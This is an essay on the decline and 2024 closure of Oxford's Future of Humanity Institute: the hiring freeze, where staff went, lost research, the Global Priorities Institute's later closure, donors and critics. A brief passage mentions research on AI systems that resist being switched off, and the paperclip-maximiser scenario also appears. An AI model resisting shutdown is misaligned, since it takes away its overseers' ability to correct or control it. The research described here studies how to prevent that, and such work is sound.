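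Kulveit's experience shows why some researchers may have preferred an organisation of their own. During the first wave of Covid-19, he led a forecasting project that advised officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned of a second wave. A philanthropic donor offered to fund this, but according to Ough, the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Kulveit stayed until 2023, so this was not the immediate reason he left, but a small nonprofit could have hired the engineers directly.

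Of the three researchers in the table who stayed until the end, only Ord remained at Oxford, where he moved to the Martin School to work on AI governance. Hammond went to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a new centre in Stockholm. His work there is probably closest to FHI's older and stranger interests. At FHI he had begun a programme called Grand Futures on the physical limits of what intelligent life could achieve, and in late 2024 he was about to publish a very long book on the subject.

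At least ten of the twelve worked mainly on AI after leaving, partly because AI companies, governments and donors were all hiring for this work during the freeze. Even a healthy FHI would have lost some of these people. Researchers with less marketable interests had fewer places to go.

A list of prominent people also makes the outcome look better than it was. These twelve are easy to trace because they did well or were already well known, and they are a small share of the people who worked at FHI over 19 years. Sandberg writes that the junior researchers "have gone on to great things", and Bostrom writes that former staff hold prominent positions, but neither says how many left research or struggled to find another post. Junior researchers whose contracts ran out during the freeze probably had the most to lose, and they are the least likely to appear in an article about FHI's famous names.

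## Did the closure harm research on existential risk and AI safety?

The freeze did most of its damage while FHI was still open, and the institute had already lost most of its people by the time it closed. Parts of the wider field grew quickly in the same years, mostly for reasons unconnected with FHI, so the field's size is a poor measure of how much the loss of FHI harmed research.

### What the freeze cost

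According to Sandberg, FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy gave it in 2018, because the Faculty had little capacity for hiring and then imposed the freeze. He does not say how much remained or what happened to it. If the money went back to the funder, it could have paid for similar work elsewhere, and the field would have lost less than FHI did.

FHI's staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level by June 2022, but its decline was worse than the drop in headcount. In 2017 it was building its AI governance programme and was a year away from its largest grant, while in 2022 it could not count on replacing staff who left.

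FHI could be productive even when it was small. Sandberg counts 40 journal papers and five books between November 2005 and July 2007, though some of this was probably work done to pay the bills. The Future of Humanity Institute website's list of key papers reflects the later decline, with 20 papers from 2018 to 2021 but only six from 2022 and 2023. Bostrom, Ord or Sandberg wrote or co-wrote five of those six. The most recent papers listed under AI safety and under biological risk are from 2021. FHI's staff chose the list, and GovAI's departure explains some of the drop, but the pattern fits Sandberg's complaint that the freeze drove out lead researchers and, above all, junior researchers.

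FHI had relied on its two training schemes to find such people. Its job advertisements drew many applicants, but staff often found them too attached to narrow topics and uninterested in connecting their research to other people's. FHI's remedy was Cotton-Barratt's Research Scholars Programme for young researchers. The second scheme, doctoral scholarships, supported Oxford students in fields as varied as law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. The freeze stopped FHI from taking on new research scholars about two years after the Research Scholars Programme began.

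FHI had always expected most of its junior staff to move on, so the main loss from ending these schemes was the people it would have taken on later, whom nobody can identify. GovAI's fellowships now train far more people than FHI ever did, but they are for AI governance and most last three months, so they don't replace a scheme that let a zoologist spend several years thinking about human extinction.

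FHI's staff also believe that Oxford's bureaucracy led to deaths during the pandemic. They cite Jan Kulveit's Covid-19 forecasting, which was never expanded. "We had the best forecasters and some idea about what was coming," Kulveit told Ough. He thought universities processed grants too slowly for such a fast-moving crisis, and he began to worry that they would also be too slow for other risks FHI studied.

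His worry seems justified, but the claim about lives is much harder to support. Forecasts save lives only if governments act on them, and Ough offers no estimate of what these forecasts would have achieved. The donor's offer also probably preceded the freeze, which Ough dates to late 2020, because it came early enough to help warn of a second wave. The episode is therefore better evidence of the drawbacks of working inside a large university than of the harm done by the freeze.

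### What the closure added

By 2024 FHI barely functioned as an institute. Its seminars had been tailing off since 2022, when its staff also lost the ability to update their own website. Hammond told Ough that it had felt as though FHI was "dying a slow death". Most of the well-known researchers who stayed to the end found other posts in the same field, so the closure probably caused little immediate loss of research.

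Closing FHI removed any chance of a recovery. The institute still had a famous name, contacts in several governments and a place in a university that could award doctorates. But a recovery would have required the Faculty to lift the freeze and someone to lead the rebuilding, and Bostrom was an unlikely candidate. Before the closure he had written on his website that FHI had "basically served out its purpose", and he told Ough afterwards that he had had enough of academia. FHI would probably have kept shrinking if Oxford had left it open in 2024 without changing anything else.

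Sandberg, an FHI researcher, writes in the institute's final report that it "could have achieved far more than it did", and in his more personal essay he says that it closed before its time. His next remark in the report, that FHI "did not live past its time", can make the closure sound almost harmless. He means that FHI avoided the fate of organisations that lose their purpose and go on using up resources.

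The other remark comes from a eulogy Toby Ord gave when the remaining staff and some friends met in an Oxford pub for what they now call FHI's wake. According to Ough, Ord said that the institute's death had been "over-determined", that it had far outlasted its original three years, and that its offspring were alive and well. Even while consoling his friends, he concluded that perhaps nothing would replace the kind of organisation FHI had been, though perhaps that was okay.

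### Whether anything took its place

Several organisations now study AI governance or AI safety with more money and people than FHI had. The stronger argument that the field lost something is that none of them protects open-ended, interdisciplinary work as FHI did. Ough, a sympathetic observer, thinks no existing organisation produces even half as many philosophical ideas as FHI did.

A 2010 paper by Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand is an example of the work he has in mind. They asked how far to trust a calculation that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Suppose physicists calculate that a particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the planet, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their reasoning contains a serious mistake. The chance of a mistake is a million times larger than the risk they calculated, so the calculation alone gives little reassurance. The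 paper found flaws in earlier safety analyses of accelerators and suggested how to make later ones more reliable. The paper belongs to no single discipline, and few organisations set up to influence AI policy would have a reason to pay for it.

FHI would also be hard to copy. One member told Sandberg that it had depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and that an administrator who merely reproduced its structure would be running a cargo cult. The same member thought the culture had already spread through the effective altruism movement and the online communities around LessWrong. Ough mentions an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, California, but only as a proposal.

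The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford closed at the end of July 2025, a little over 15 months after FHI, according to its website. When Oxford told the Oxford Times in 2024 that others in the university were likely to continue FHI's work, the institute looked like the best evidence for that claim. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down*, called it probably the closest thing to FHI at Oxford.

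The Global Priorities Institute opened in January 2018 to study how people can do the most good. *Global Priorities Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, records that it started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors. The institute's philosophers, economists and psychologists published steadily in established journals, and it held 20 academic workshops. Participants in its training scheme for people planning a doctorate in economics went on to universities including Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics.

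The Global Priorities Institute also continued some of FHI's research. FHI researchers had argued that people may underestimate the danger of past catastrophes, because a catastrophe bad enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to record it. They called this bias the "anthropic shadow", and in 2024 Teruji Thomas of the institute wrote a paper disputing their argument. Patrick Butlin, the lead author of a 2023 report on AI consciousness that FHI counts among its key papers, later worked on the same subject at the institute. Elliott Thornley studied how to design AI systems that would not resist being switched off.

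The institute's website gives no reason for the closure. It could have resulted from a lack of money, the departure of key staff, a decision by its leaders or trouble with the Faculty. Open Philanthropy had recommended about £2.4 million for the institute's running costs, paid through Oxford and an outside charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation. The institute therefore had a generous donor, but the funding does not show whether that support was going to continue. The closure does not prove that the Faculty was hostile to this kind of research, though it does weaken the suggestion that FHI would have been safe if it had behaved more like this neighbour.

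Some of the work continues in Oxford, mostly on AI, at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and elsewhere. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, which promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that the university meant it as a replacement, though he notes that its staff were entirely new and that it paid far more attention to classical philosophy than FHI had. He reports that by 2025 Ord and Fin Moorhouse, another former FHI researcher, were working together again at Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit, independent of the university, that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Oxford's prediction was therefore partly right about AI, but it looks doubtful for the rest of FHI's subjects, because both of the Faculty's institutes for such work have closed.

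FHI's closing statement argues that subjects which once "struggled to eke out a precarious existence" in one philosophy department now have a place in AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and specialised university centres. That is true, but this growth, including GovAI's, cannot show what a healthy FHI would have added. AI systems improved rapidly after 2020 and governments took notice, so AI governance would have grown whether or not FHI had survived. Ough thinks the world would have invented the field even if FHI had never existed, but later and with fewer experts.

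Counting jobs also misses the contribution FHI's supporters value most, noticing important questions before other people did. If a healthy FHI would have opened up another new subject after 2020, that subject may not exist yet, and no survey of the field would show that it is missing. But supporters cannot show that FHI would have done this again.

### Companies, donors and universities

AI companies and nonprofits can do some things that FHI could not. Safety researchers at a company can study its most advanced models directly, and a nonprofit can hire without a university's approval. However, neither can award a doctorate on its own. A company can also decide what its researchers publish, and it has a financial interest in what they find. The objection to Allan Dafoe's move to DeepMind was about this financial interest.

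David Thorstad's work at the Global Priorities Institute is a good example of the independence a university can offer. While on its staff, he published papers challenging the enormous value that many of his colleagues placed on reducing existential risk. He also criticised the idea, central to *Superintelligence*, that AI could rapidly improve itself to far beyond human ability. The institute's largest known donor treated its grants to the institute as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, so Thorstad was criticising the assumptions behind some of his own institute's funding. An AI company or a campaign group would have less reason to employ someone to do that.

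These institutes still depended on donors while they were at universities. Until 2016 FHI got about 60% of its money from the Oxford Martin School and 20% each from the insurer Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy then became its most important funder and also supported the Global Priorities Institute and GovAI. A change in Open Philanthropy's plans could therefore affect research at universities as well as at nonprofits.

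In June 2024, shortly after FHI closed, Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund Open Philanthropy's grants, said it would leave a handful of causes that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. According to *An update from Good Ventures*, it also had no plans to enter new causes in the near term. The decision about new causes mattered more than the cuts for research like FHI's, which depended on finding subjects that few people were yet willing to fund. Sandberg concluded from FHI's history that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large grant.

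### Critics who see no loss

Some critics think the world is better off without FHI. A writer for the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that follows the politics of genetic technology, called the institute's closure "good news" in *End of the Future of Humanity*. The article links FHI to a long history of racist thinking about intelligence at Oxford.

Émile Torres, a former longtermist, has made the most sustained case against FHI's ideas. *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies* (Torres, 2023) describes longtermism as a vision in which people re-engineer humanity, colonise space and plunder the resources of the cosmos. In the Current Affairs interview *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), Torres also warns that a promise of astronomical value in the future can excuse dubious conduct now, because almost any harm to people alive today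 can look small if trillions of future lives are at stake.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group longtermism with transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism and effective altruism under the acronym TESCREAL. In a paper presented on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence rests on values inherited from Anglo-American eugenics.

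FHI has ties to most of these movements, including through the Extropian mailing list and the blog that led to LessWrong. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Ord helped found effective altruism. But a shared history does not show that these people hold the same beliefs or that their arguments are wrong. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes the group as only loosely connected and questions whether the label explains anything.

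Another reply, the EA Forum post *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism*, addresses the philosophy. It points out that the case for protecting the future does not require space colonies or vast numbers of simulated minds, and still works if humanity stays on Earth and lasts only as long as a typical mammal species. It adds that Ord's book *The Precipice* connects concern for the future with older traditions, including conservatism and obligations to the past. This answers the charge that longtermism depends on an extravagant vision of the future. It does not fully answer the worry about excusing present harm, because the future population would still be far larger than the present one.

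Even if Torres and Gebru are right, closing FHI achieved little. They are mainly concerned with the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and those companies did not need FHI to continue.

Carla Cremer, the former research scholar, criticises FHI on grounds closer to its own aims. She told Ough that much of its research was of low quality and may have harmed people's understanding of global risk. She thinks FHI was wrong to treat AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers, and that researchers should study the people, institutions and pressures that produce danger in general. Ough gives the example of factory farming, which makes new animal diseases more likely. Researchers on existential risk have promoted better protective equipment, which limits the damage from a pandemic but does not address its source. FHI usually replied that such underlying causes matter,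 but that a small institute could not expect quick results from studying them. That is a reasonable defence of its priorities, though it also gives a successor reason not to simply repeat them.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is more generous, crediting FHI with supporting its public claims with serious research. He thinks Bostrom's famous example of a single AI that turns the world into paperclips is out of date, since AI now seems to be developing as many separate systems. But he hesitates to call it a mistake, because meaningful AI did not yet exist when Bostrom popularised the idea.

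Ough raises the possibility that FHI helped to speed up the development of the very powerful AI it warned about. People like Sam Altman, who praised *Superintelligence* soon after it came out and went on to lead OpenAI, might have taken less interest in such AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. When Ough asked Bostrom whether the institute had been a success, he replied that it was too early to tell.
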